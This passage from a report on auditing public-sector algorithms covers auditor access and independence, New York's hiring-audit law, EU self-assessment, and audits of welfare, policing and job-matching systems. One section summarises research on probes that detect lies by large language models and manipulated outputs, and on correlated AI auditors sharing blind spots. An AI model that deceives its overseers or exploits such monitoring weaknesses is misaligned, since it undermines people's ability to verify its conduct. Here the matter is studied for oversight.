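Interviews with nine vendors and ten public officials help explain this. The coalition publishes the FactSheets in a searchable registry, so vendors treat them partly as advertising, and one vendor wanted to "maximize the eyeballs". Vendors also worry about competitors and legal liability. Some officials still found the forms useful for starting conversations in which vendors later disclosed more. That is a reasonable use, but it doesn't give an auditor evidence that anyone could verify.

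The right to publish matters most when the findings are bad. Brundage and colleagues report that contracts for assessing advanced AI are usually confidential, and sometimes the public doesn't learn who the assessor was. A public body may have good reasons to redact some details, but it is a problem if the body a report criticises also decides what to remove. One remedy is to let the auditor judge the redactions. For example, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, read an unredacted safety document from the developer Anthropic and could then say publicly whether the cuts in the published version were reasonable.

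### What access lets an auditor establish

Even an auditor with no conflicts of interest can establish only as much as their access allows.

| Access | What the auditor can establish | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | How often the system selects each group | Whether the outputs are genuine, and what produced them |
| Raw scores and model internals | How the model reaches a result, and whether reported outputs fit its calculations | Why the agency uses it, and what staff do with the result |
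| Documents and staff | The purpose, the legal basis, who approved changes and what managers knew | Whether the system behaves as people describe it |

In 2024 the debate was mainly about the first two rows. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argued that auditors need at least black-box access, meaning access to a system's outputs. Casper and colleagues (2024) instead emphasized the limits of such access in their title, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. Goyal and colleagues have since tested how much access matters and whether more data or computing power can make up for having less of it.

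They simulated auditors by training small neural networks, called probes, to do an auditor's job. In the first task, a probe estimated how differently a model treats two groups. For a model *f*, this gap is the difference between the average predictions for groups A and B:

gap = | average of *f* in group A − average of *f* in group B |

Goyal and colleagues built 1,650 small models with gaps of different sizes. They varied the number of queries from 4 to 100, the size of the probe, and its access to the model's internals. With larger probes, more queries cut the average error in the estimated gap by 0.04 to 0.10, on a scale where the gap runs from 0 to 1. Access to the model's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a property of the outputs, so a large enough set of outputs is enough to measure it.

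In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. A probe given only the final predictions did no better than chance, however much data it had. Its AUROC, the probability of ranking a random manipulated answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, stayed at about 0.50. Access to the raw score raised the AUROC by 0.08 on average, the internal layer nearest the output added another 0.06, and the layer nearest the input 0.05.

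A third task, detecting lies by large language models, gave mixed results. Access to one internal layer improved detection more than a thirtyfold increase in data did. But probes with full access and the most data averaged only 0.67 on new kinds of lies, compared with 0.99 on the kind they were trained on.

The models in the first two tasks had just five input variables and artificial data, so the exact figures won't carry over to a benefits office, though the contrast between the tasks probably will. An auditor who wants to compare how often a fraud model flags each group should first ask for a large set of cases. An auditor who has reason to doubt that the outputs are real needs the model's internals or records taken directly from the live system, because more of the same outputs won't help.

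Goyal and colleagues did not test access to documents and staff. Brundage and colleagues propose letting auditors read incident reports, internal risk assessments and meeting notes, and conduct interviews, if necessary on company premises and under a confidentiality agreement. If a company refuses access without a good reason, they say the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do.

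### Grading independence, including for AI auditors

Official guidance tends to treat auditors as either independent or not. The UK government's September 2026 risk toolkit for public-sector AI suggests testing by people "independent from the AI project team" but doesn't specify how independent they must be. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, propose three scales, each from 0 to 3.

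| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the auditor's AI shares with the audited AI | How well the evidence resists tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The operators review their own system | The same model family, tools and hosting | The system's own account |
| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | Tools, safeguards or hosting, but a different model version | Logs that the provider controls |
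| 2 | An outside firm that the audited organisation pays | At most a cloud service | Signed logs that an outside witness can check for later changes |
| 3 | A third party appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable access | No learned component, and anyone can rerun the key checks | Records that secure hardware ties to the code that produced them |

An audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades, because someone who wants an undeserved pass needs to get around only one safeguard. If a regulator appoints an auditor who runs the audited company's own AI model on that company's self-reported logs, the audit gets 0.

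The middle scale matters because auditors increasingly use AI tools themselves, and similar models tend to make similar mistakes. Suppose the audited system and the auditor's AI each miss a fault with probability *p*, and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses. Then:

probability that both miss = *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

If two AI auditors each miss 10% of faults, 1% of faults get past both when their errors are unrelated, and 10% when they always fail together, in which case the second auditor adds nothing. Adding more models of the same kind doesn't solve this, because *n* auditors with correlation *ρ* provide only as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an experiment in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided about as much information as two independent judges, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. Those judges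 were scoring text, so the figure may differ for audits.

Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate how several audit arrangements would perform. In their model, an external firm that uses the audited system's model family reports 8.9% of the faults in the categories it handles worst, while an internal team with different technology and better records reports 51.6%. These numbers illustrate the argument but don't test it, because the inputs were chosen rather than measured. Still, Ghanem and Al-Bander make a good case that hiring an outside firm achieves little if it brings the same blind spots. The calculation also shows a weakness in their scheme. The internal team fails the suggested minimum for high-risk systems, a grade of 2 on every scale, yet outperforms an audit that just meets it (45.8%).

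Under the proposal, AI tools may gather evidence and suggest lines of inquiry, but a named human must sign the opinion and have the authority to withhold it. The proposal is meant for AI agents that act with little supervision. Ghanem and Al-Bander think a conventional audit is enough for a classifier that scores applications but leaves the decision to a human. Even so, the first and third scales apply easily to such a classifier. A department that tests its own fraud model can't score above 1 for control of the auditor, however good its statisticians are. Tamper-proof records may still be incomplete, so Ghanem and Al-Bander propose that each important record state which cases it covers and which it leaves out.

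### New York City's experiment

New York City has run the main trial of compulsory outside audits. Under *Local Law 144 of 2021*, which took effect in July 2023, private employers and city agencies may not use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has examined them within the past year. The auditor must have no financial stake in the employer or the outcome, but the employer chooses and pays the auditor. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) explains that the required measure, the impact ratio, divides each group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. Auditors calculate it by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The employer must publish the results and tell applicants about the tool.

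In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students check 391 employers for audit results about five months after the law took effect. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13.

The other 373 employers didn't necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such a tool, and others may have put the report somewhere hard to find. Employers also have considerable freedom to decide that the law doesn't apply to them. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a human's. Two employers could therefore use identical software and have different duties, depending on how they describe their hiring process. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether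 the employer should have published one.

Employers also have a financial reason not to publish their audits. The city can fine them up to $1,500 a day for a violation, or $547,500 over a year, but a published audit showing a large disparity could help someone bring a much more expensive discrimination case. The law doesn't prohibit tools with poor ratios. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above the 0.8 warning level, but this may reflect which employers chose to publish more than how hiring software performs in general.

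Later research found more audits but no major change. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected every report they could find up to November 2024. They found 44, which covered 116 audits and accounted for about 2% of the 500 largest American companies. For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners and concluded that the law had not effectively established an auditing regime, partly because it leaves key terms unclear. Cen and Alur point out that the law also lets the auditor decide how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, whose firm sells software for these audits, list data reliability and the coverage of demographic groups among the problems they met. Most employers lease their tools, and neither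 they nor their auditors usually have access to the vendor's training data, which the law does not require the vendor to provide.

Some employers responded by giving up the tools, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). That may have protected some applicants from biased software, but it also makes the small number of audits harder to interpret.

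Enforcement depended mainly on complaints, and applicants who don't know that software screened them have little reason to complain. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, judged the city's enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025. According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the city's consumer and worker protection department had found one possible breach among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found 17. The department had particular trouble when employers disclosed neither their use of AI nor an audit, according to the Comptroller's own summary, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's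 recommendations.

The city's knowledge of its own software is also incomplete. City & State (2026) reports that another state audit, in August 2026, found that the city relied on its agencies to declare which AI tools they use. A compulsory audit law needs a reliable list of the systems it covers, because a register of completed audits can't show which systems haven't been audited.

### Self-assessment under the EU AI Act

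Article 43 of the EU's AI Act lets providers do their own conformity assessment, with no compulsory outside check, for nearly all the high-risk uses the Act lists, including recruitment, education, public benefits, policing, migration and the courts. A public authority that builds its own benefits model would therefore assess its own product. Biometric systems are the main exception. As Berendt and colleagues explain, their providers may choose between an internal and an external assessment if harmonised standards (official technical standards for meeting the Act's requirements) are available. AI in products such as medical devices follows existing product law, which usually requires an outside body.

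These rules are not yet in force for most high-risk systems. Ghanem and Al-Bander report that an amending law adopted in June 2026 postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Smuha (2025), in *The European Union's AI Act*, objects that providers judge whether their systems' remaining risks are "acceptable", although other people will bear those risks. A provider may also conclude that a system on the Act's high-risk list poses no significant risk, and so avoid the high-risk requirements. Berendt and colleagues add that journalists and civil society groups have often found harms that internal checks missed or did not disclose, citing a welfare fraud model in Rotterdam and Workday's recruitment software. The Workday example is weaker than they suggest, because the court had only allowed an age-discrimination claim to proceed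 collectively and had not found that the software discriminated.

There are practical arguments for letting providers assess their own systems. Self-assessment costs less than an outside audit, and Brundage and colleagues accept that some small companies might abandon a product if they had to pay for one. Providers also know their systems best, while outside expertise is scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on independent safety evaluation of the most advanced AI. Auditing a model used to decide benefit claims takes different, more widely available skills, but a sudden legal requirement could still lead to long waits or careless audits. A provider can repeat its own tests after every update, whereas an outside auditor's conclusions may be out of date within weeks.

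These arguments support internal testing, but they don't rule out an outside check of the results. Article 43(6) of the Act empowers the European Commission to extend outside assessment to the other listed uses, and Berendt and colleagues want Germany to press for this. The Commission could begin with systems that can cut off someone's income or take away their liberty, because missed faults do the most damage there and the number of audits would be manageable. Outside assessment would still leave some conflicts of interest, since providers normally choose and pay the assessor.

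ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard published in 2025, addresses some of these conflicts. It sets requirements for organisations that audit and certify AI management systems, the policies and procedures an organisation uses to govern its AI. It requires certifiers to be impartial and adds requirements for AI competence to the general rules for certification bodies. Ghanem and Al-Bander note that the standard doesn't address whether an auditor's AI tools share the audited system's weaknesses, or whether anyone could have altered the evidence. Kuehnert and colleagues found that public agencies often take ISO certificates as a sign of good practice when vendors tell them little else. Such a certificate concerns how a supplier manages its AI, so a benefits office would still have to test whether the model it bought treats claimants fairly.

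## What audits of public-sector systems have found

Staff at Barcelona Activa, the city council's employment agency, also rely on a commercial platform, TalentClue, to find jobseekers who suit a vacancy and draw up shortlists for employers. Gemma Galdón-Clavell's *Applied and Filtered* (August 2026) follows this process from the vacancy to the hiring decision. Galdón-Clavell's firm, Eticas, did the audit under an EU research grant that limited it to bias and fairness. Eticas listed privacy and governance as possible risks but did not measure them. The paper recommends continuous monitoring with support from outside evaluators, a service that a firm like Eticas could sell.

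### Seven stages in Barcelona

Eticas obtained about 497,000 entries from September 2017 to September 2022. Each entry pairs one candidate with one vacancy, so the same person can appear many times. The process has seven stages:

1. An employer sends in a vacancy.
2. The agency assigns it to one of its analysts.
3. The analyst turns the employer's wishes into filters and keywords.
4. The analyst searches TalentClue.
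5. TalentClue returns the profiles that match.
6. The analyst reads them and picks a shortlist.
7. The employer interviews candidates and decides.

The agency doesn't record which keywords an analyst chooses or why someone is left off a shortlist, and it doesn't systematically collect the employers' decisions. TalentClue lets analysts filter candidates by sex and age, but nobody records when they do. The vendor has not told the agency or the auditors how the platform matches and ranks people, and the agency can't see who is missing from the results. An auditor can therefore measure the outcomes but can't tell whether the software or the analyst was responsible for them.

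### Equal hiring totals, unequal shortlists

Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference small enough to be due to chance, but the shortlists were less evenly split between women and men.

| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary under €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| Salary €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
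| Salary over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

Women competed as well as men for low-paid and part-time jobs but did worse for better-paid and full-time ones. The gap was also wide among candidates aged 46 to 55, where analysts shortlisted 13.3% of men and 10.4% of women. On average, the vacancies matched to women had a minimum salary €1,147 lower than those matched to men. Women's concentration in low-paying sectors doesn't fully explain the salary difference, because it appeared within 15 of the 20 sectors and was statistically significant in 12. In real estate and architecture, women were 27.0% of the matched candidates but only 14.6% of those shortlisted, while in healthcare their share rose at shortlisting.

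Galdón-Clavell argues, correctly, that an audit of overall hiring rates would have passed this system. The lack of a breakdown by salary and age is only part of the reason. Even comparing all men with all women would have shown a gap of about 6.5 percentage points in shortlisting in 2017. The gap disappears from the hiring totals partly because so few entries get that far. For Spanish candidates, the agency forwarded the person to an employer in only about one entry in 200. An auditor should therefore compare groups at each stage before breaking them down further.

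By 2022 the shortlisting gap had narrowed to less than 1.3 points. The share of entries shortlisted had also fallen, from about 18% to 9%, and Galdón-Clavell doesn't rule out that this explains the narrower gap. But if women's chances relative to men's had stayed the same, halving the rates would have left a gap of just over 3 points. Women's relative chances therefore seem to have improved, though the cause can't be determined from the data. Auditors in 2017 and 2022 would have reached quite different conclusions, although the agency had no record of retraining a model or trying to correct the gap.

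### How far the Barcelona figures can be trusted

The data don't include candidates' skills, qualifications or experience, so they can't show whether analysts passed over women who were as well qualified as the men they chose. Gender is missing from 24% of records and country of origin from 14.5%. Galdón-Clavell reports differences in outcome and does not claim to know whether the candidate pool, the platform or the analysts caused them.

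People aged 55 and over make up 15.6% of Barcelona's workforce but are entirely missing from the data, which is its most striking gap. The agency may not reach them, analysts or employers may exclude them, or someone may have removed them when preparing the dataset. In the last case, the gap would be a fault in the records, not evidence of discrimination.

Some of the groups are very small. Analysts shortlisted 3.51% of the 285 entries for non-binary candidates, or about 10. At the men's rate, they would have shortlisted 34, and chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The paper also reports that the agency forwarded none of the 285 entries to an employer, but this is much weaker evidence of a difference. At the rate for Spanish candidates, there would be about a 23% chance of that happening.

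The results by origin are weaker still. Analysts shortlisted 10.27% of Spanish candidates, 5.80% of those from other EU countries and 6.48% of those from outside the EU. Language skills or unrecognised qualifications might explain some of the gap. The figures also seem to contain a mistake, because the paper reports 242 non-EU candidates and says 0.077% of them were forwarded to employers, which would be less than one person.

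The findings on salary and full-time work rest on much larger numbers and are the strongest in the audit. But the audit uses standard significance tests, which treat every entry as independent. If the same people appear repeatedly, the results are less certain than the tests suggest.

### Nine Dutch government algorithms

Eticas examined one process in depth. In *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), the Netherlands Court of Audit, the national audit office, applied the basic requirements in its 2021 framework to nine algorithms at nine organisations. It chose both simple and complex algorithms that were in use, affected citizens or businesses and carried a high risk of irresponsible use.

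Three of the nine Dutch government algorithms examined by the Netherlands Court of Audit met all the basic requirements. The court's press release, *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022), identifies them as a system that decides whether people are medically fit to drive, one that matches traffic fines to number plates, and one that checks the regularity of benefit payments. The court deliberately looked for risky cases, so its results don't mean that two-thirds of all Dutch government algorithms would fail.

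Some of the failures would not show up in any test of a model's accuracy. Six of the nine organisations did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data. The migration directorate and the National Office for Identity Data had outsourced development and management without agreeing who was responsible for what. The identity office could not check for itself whether its software judged passport photographs correctly, which could lead to discrimination. The police did not check for bias in the Criminality Anticipation System, which forecasts where and when the risk of incidents is high.

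Two years later, for *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 government organisations about their use of AI. They reported 433 systems, of which 167 were still experiments. The court found that the organisations had not weighed the risks against the benefits for more than half of the systems, and that only 5% of the systems appeared in the public Algorithm Register. It also found that organisations had an incentive to classify their systems as low risk. As in New York City, the figures depend on what the organisations declared.

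### A police system on the motorways

The Dutch court of audit, the Algemene Rekenkamer, now examines algorithms as part of its yearly audit of ministries. It examines three a year, according to a minister's letter published by the Tweede Kamer, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025). In May 2026, the court's *Verantwoordingsonderzoek JenV* reported on iTrechter, a police system that searches data from sensors such as number-plate cameras for patterns that might indicate a crime.

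The court looked at how a team that patrols the main roads uses iTrechter. When a vehicle fits a profile, the system produces a "hit", and officers decide from experience whether to follow it up. They need more than one hit before they can use their police powers. The court checked 48 risks and found that the police controlled most of them at least partly. The police must justify each profile, a public prosecutor has to approve it, and no profile may run for longer than a year.

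Serious gaps remained. The police had not carried out the data protection impact assessment that the law requires. For this team's profiles, they also didn't record whether officers followed up each hit or whether the follow-up led to anything. Without that information, an auditor can't calculate the system's precision or compare it between groups, and the prosecutor who approves a new profile has no figures on how well earlier ones worked.

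When members of parliament asked for more detail, the court replied in the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026) that the police gave objective reasons for the characteristics they used, which reduced the risk of direct discrimination. The police had taken no measures against indirect discrimination, which can happen when a profile describes behaviour that is more common in one group. For about half the profiles the court examined, the police had not explicitly justified why they needed the personal data.

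### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

Unlike national audit offices, journalists cannot require agencies to cooperate. Lighthouse Reports contacted dozens of cities about their welfare-fraud systems, and only Rotterdam handed over its model. The city refused to release the training data on privacy grounds, but then accidentally included the data in the code behind a set of charts.

In 2017, Rotterdam began using a model to rank its welfare recipients by their estimated risk of fraud. According to a story republished by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, the city had trained it on 12,707 earlier investigations. The model used 315 pieces of information, including caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. Each year, the city selected the people with the highest scores, an average of 1,000. Some had to show bank statements, and others received home visits.

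Lighthouse ran counterfactual tests on two copies of the training data, making everyone in one copy a man and everyone in the other a woman. The women were 1.25 times as likely as the men to be in the high-risk group. In the same test on variables that measure command of Dutch, people with poor Dutch were about 2.22 times as likely as fluent speakers to be in that group. An invented migrant mother was more than five times as likely to be in it as an invented single Dutch man.

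The experiment also showed that comparing average scores had hidden part of the effect of sex, because men and women differed in other characteristics that affected the score. Women's average score was 0.01 higher than men's on a scale from 0 to 1, but when Lighthouse changed only the recorded sex, the difference grew to almost 0.02.

Age influenced the scores most, and young people scored higher. But the training data included only 52 people under 27, while a representative set would have included about 880, so there was very little evidence for this pattern.

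Lighthouse could not tell whether the model made more mistakes about women, because the city did not disclose which past investigations had found fraud. The training data were also unrepresentative, since about half the people in them had broken a rule, compared with 21% in a random sample. But the city's own evaluation found the model only 50% better than random selection, which makes it hard to defend on grounds of accuracy. If that means 50% more of the investigations found a broken rule, the share rose from 21% to about 32%, and roughly two-thirds of the people investigated had done nothing wrong, even by accident.

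### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to avoid these mistakes with Smart Check, a model it began designing in 2019 to pick out welfare applications that deserved a closer look. Caseworkers did this by hand. The city wanted fewer investigations, a higher share that found a problem, and no bias against vulnerable groups. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the team trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 characteristics and left out sex, nationality and age.

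Lighthouse Reports designed its own tests, and the city ran them and returned totals so that no personal data left its systems. This meant trusting the city's figures, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results. For the first version of the model, the totals were:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
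| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who didn't need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city chose the second measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. On that measure, non-Dutch applicants fared about 30% worse than Dutch applicants, and on the third, the false positive rate, they fared 70% worse. The two figures differ because a smaller share of the non-Dutch applicants in these data had nothing to investigate. On the last measure, the model treated Dutch applicants worse.

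The city also tested its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do before introducing a model. Smart Check was more likely to wrongly flag men and people without Dutch nationality, while the caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Replacing the caseworkers with the model would therefore have changed which groups were wrongly flagged more often.

To correct the model, the team changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases judged worth investigating, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to those without one, and it did the reverse among the other cases. In tests, this removed most of the difference by nationality but widened the gap between parents and people without children, which the team had not tried to correct.

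The city then used the new version on real applications for about three months in mid-2023. The bias came back in the opposite direction, with women 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals more likely than others. The model also sent more people for investigation than caseworkers had, without being noticeably better at finding problems.

Lighthouse thinks the city set the threshold for a flag too low. More than half the training cases had been labelled worth investigating, while caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of recipients. A low threshold could explain the extra investigations, but not the change in the direction of the bias.

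The Participation Council, a 15-member committee that includes benefit recipients and their advocates, persuaded the city to use fewer variables but still called for an end to the project in March 2022. It argued that screening every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The council was objecting to the system's purpose, so equal error rates would not have resolved its objection.

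### Student grants

DUO, the Dutch student-grant agency, pays a larger grant to students who live away from their parents, and it checked whether some of them were really still living at home. Until 2023 it chose whom to check partly by using a simple risk profile based on age, type of education and distance from the parents' address. In 2024 the Dutch organisation Algorithm Audit found that the profile had selected students with a non-European migration background more often than others, although none of its criteria recorded a student's origin.

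### What happened after the audits

Amsterdam shelved Smart Check in November 2023 after the city's pilot of the system failed. The city had treated the project as an experiment it could stop, and the data it collected made the failure hard to dispute. It has been less candid in its public Algorithm Register. In the *Researchworthiness* entry for Smart Check, last changed in September 2025, the city marks the system as out of use but still claims that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process and assesses applications better than staff do. The city had hoped for both results before the pilot.

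Rotterdam also stopped using its model, but not because of the outside analysis. The city said its own tests had found bias that it could not remove, even after changing the variables four times. The Pulitzer Center's article says the journalists' 2023 investigation forced the suspension, but Lighthouse dates the suspension to mid-2021, before it had the model. Lighthouse's work mainly let the public see what the city had been using, and Rotterdam accepted the findings. The city was working on a replacement but would not share the details.

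The government responded most strongly in the student-grant case. DUO stopped using the profile, the education minister apologised, and in late 2024 the government set aside €61 million to repay more than 10,000 current and former students.

The Court of Audit's work has led to less visible change. The court makes recommendations to ministers and parliament. After its 2022 audit, the junior minister for digitisation promised to work with the organisations on the shortcomings. The court found the responses of the police and the migration service "particularly worrying" because they seemed at odds with that promise. Four years later the police were using another system without safeguards against indirect discrimination. They had also been planning for five years to replace iTrechter's outdated software but had not done so.

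*Applied and Filtered* acknowledges the Barcelona agency's cooperation but reports no changes in response to the findings. The newest data were almost four years old when the audit appeared, so the process may have changed for other reasons.

Birhane and colleagues found a similar pattern in a survey of 341 AI audits, only some of which led to the intended accountability. They link an audit's effect to its design, its methods and the institutions around it. In the Dutch cities, the officials who received the bad results could switch the system off themselves. The Court of Audit has to persuade a minister, who then has to persuade the police. Galdón-Clavell can only recommend changes, and some of the most important information belongs to a vendor that has no duty to respond.

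Switching a system off doesn't always make decisions fairer. The Court of Audit warned about this after the Social Insurance Bank stopped using an algorithm to assess applications for personal care budgets, which left staff with more manual work and fewer warnings of possible misuse. When Amsterdam gave up Smart Check, its caseworkers still chose whom to investigate, and the city had already measured their bias against women and Dutch nationals.

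## Why a human is wanted in the decision

Many people would still prefer biased caseworkers like Amsterdam's to a model, and accuracy alone doesn't explain why. There are at least five reasons to want a human in such a decision, and the human has to provide something different for each.

| Reason | What the human needs | When |
|---|---|---|
| Catching errors | Information the system lacks, and time to use it | Before the decision takes effect |
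| Fitting the decision to the individual | The person's circumstances, and discretion to act on them | While making the decision |
| Having someone answerable | Control over what the system does and where the office uses it | Throughout the system's life |
| Respecting dignity | Real attention to the person | While making the decision |
| Giving the person someone to argue with | A duty to listen, and the power to change the outcome | Before the outcome is final |

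### Catching errors

This argument works only if the system makes mistakes, the official can recognise some of them, and the official corrects more mistakes than they introduce.

AI systems and officials both make mistakes, but the American legal scholar Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, argues that machine-learning tools often make fewer on tasks that either could do. Much of the evidence comes from bail decisions, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review in *Man and Machine*. In one well-known study, judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk of offending or missing court almost as often as those with a 48% risk. In simulations, following an algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7% or jailing by up to 41.9%, and could also reduce racial disparities. Even a model trained to imitate the judges did better than they did, presumably because it left out their inconsistencies.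 But another study found that a risk tool already in use in American courts produced more false positives than judges did. Whether an algorithm is more accurate than officials therefore has to be checked for each tool.

Officials can have information that a model lacks. Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, studied 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. About 18% of the decisions did not fit any good simple formula. The researchers read the records of 100 of these and traced every one to a form error, information from outside the county, or details missing from the data, such as how violent an assault had been. The study had no data on what defendants did later, so it can't show that the magistrates used this information well. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that judges also respond to irrelevant cues, including a defendant's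 demeanour and their own fatigue.

Huq's main objection is that officials may do more harm than good. In 2005 the US Supreme Court made federal sentencing guidelines advisory, which gave judges more discretion. Differences between judges then almost doubled in some districts, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too. Huq also cites several studies in which probation officers who overrode a risk tool made its predictions less accurate.

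Simple arithmetic shows when review helps. Suppose a share *e* of the system's outputs are wrong, and the official corrects a share *c* of the wrong ones but spoils a share *d* of the right ones. Review reduces the number of errors only if

*ec* > (1 − *e*)*d*

If 10% of a system's outputs are wrong and the official corrects half of them, the official adds more errors than they remove if they wrongly change more than about 5.6% of the correct outputs. But most fraud flags are wrong. In the first section's example, 490 of 650 flagged claimants were honest. An official who cleared only half of the honest claimants, and mistakenly cleared all 160 fraudulent ones, would still reduce the number of errors from 490 to 405. Huq's objection is therefore weaker for fraud flags than for bail, although a missed fraud and a delayed payment aren't equally harmful. Experiments can measure how often people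 catch a system's errors.

### Fitting the decision to the individual

Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, examines individual justice, which requires an official to assess each case on its own merits, without comparing it with earlier cases or generalising from them. The argument for involving a human is that people are owed this kind of justice, that a model trained on past cases can only generalise, and that a human can judge a case without generalising. Binns concludes that only human judgement can meaningfully serve individual justice. Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, regards predictive algorithms in court as incompatible with the law's commitment to individual justice. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, give the example of a teacher who learns from talking to a failing student that the student is caring for siblings, and extends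 a deadline.

Huq thinks a uniform rule is sometimes fairer than individual justice, as with a military draft. Many benefit laws also list the relevant facts in advance. If entitlement depends only on income and savings, a sympathetic official has no power to consider anything else. The argument for individual justice is stronger where the law sets a broad standard, such as whether a claimant had a good reason for missing an appointment.

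Huq also denies that models must rely on generalisations while humans look at the individual, since an agency could give a model individual evidence and an official could rely on statistics. But Huq makes a useful concession about blame, using an example adapted from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop's screensaver is blue 90% of the time. Its owner, who is out, guesses that the screen is blue, while a friend walks past and sees that it is. If the screen had been another colour, the friend would have believed something different, but the owner would have guessed the same.

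Huq accepts that this difference can matter when the state holds someone responsible for a past event, but thinks governments mostly use machine learning to make predictions. Refusing a claim as fraudulent seems closer to assigning blame. It depends on whether the claimant lied on the form, while a risk score mostly reflects how people with similar claims behaved. There is a good case for requiring an official to find evidence about the particular claim before refusing it.

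The claim that humans don't decide by formula is the most doubtful. In Harris County, simple formulas (decision trees with no more than five levels) reproduced at least 85% of the decisions made by each of 17 of the 21 magistrates. That figure overstates how well the formulas fit, because Manchanda and colleagues had first removed the cases that no good formula could explain. Still, the magistrates seem to have followed rules much of the time, and the rules differed from one magistrate to another. The formulas for two of them disagreed in 94% of cases involving defendants aged 24 or younger. When the researchers matched similar cases, the same magistrate decided them alike 76% of the time, and different magistrates did so only about 55% of the time.

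Binns recognises this tension between individual justice and consistency, and adds that using human judgement unevenly can itself be unfair. If an office gives personal attention only to claimants who know how to ask for it, the rest are denied individual justice and get only the model's output.

### Having someone answerable

One argument for involving a human is that someone should answer for a wrongful decision and, because a machine can't, the official who handled the case should. Corrêa and colleagues explain that liability exists to compensate victims and deter careless behaviour, but an AI system has no legal personality and the threat of a penalty doesn't deter it.

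Huq would question the first step, because a mistake doesn't by itself prove that anyone did wrong. Criminal courts accept that they will convict some innocent people, and for Huq what matters is whether the system that made the mistake was flawed. The second step is true but doesn't always require a human in the decision, because a claimant can hold the agency responsible without identifying an official.

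In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied accidents involving automated systems and the press coverage of those accidents, and found that people may blame a human who had little control over what happened. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. According to EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography, a moral crumple zone instead protects the technology, at the expense of the nearest operator. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) describes a nurse who is blamed for not noticing that a medical chatbot had recommended a dangerous combination of drugs. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) gives the example of an operator who approves a triage category with no way to check it.

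People don't always blame the human. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) summarises conflicting experiments. In one, where a human and an automated driver shared a car and both made a mistake, participants blamed the automated driver less. In another, participants blamed automated drivers more. A third found that people held both users and developers responsible for harm but expected developers to pay more. Elish's term therefore describes a risk, which an organisation can increase. *Humanwashing* reports that a proposed EU directive on AI liability, since withdrawn, excluded systems in which a human played a role, which gave companies a reason to say that a human played a role in theirs.

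A human in the process doesn't necessarily feel responsible. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), an AI system limited the people overseeing it to six, four, two or one possible actions. Those with only one felt less responsible if a crash followed, but they didn't hold the AI or its developer any more responsible than the other participants did.

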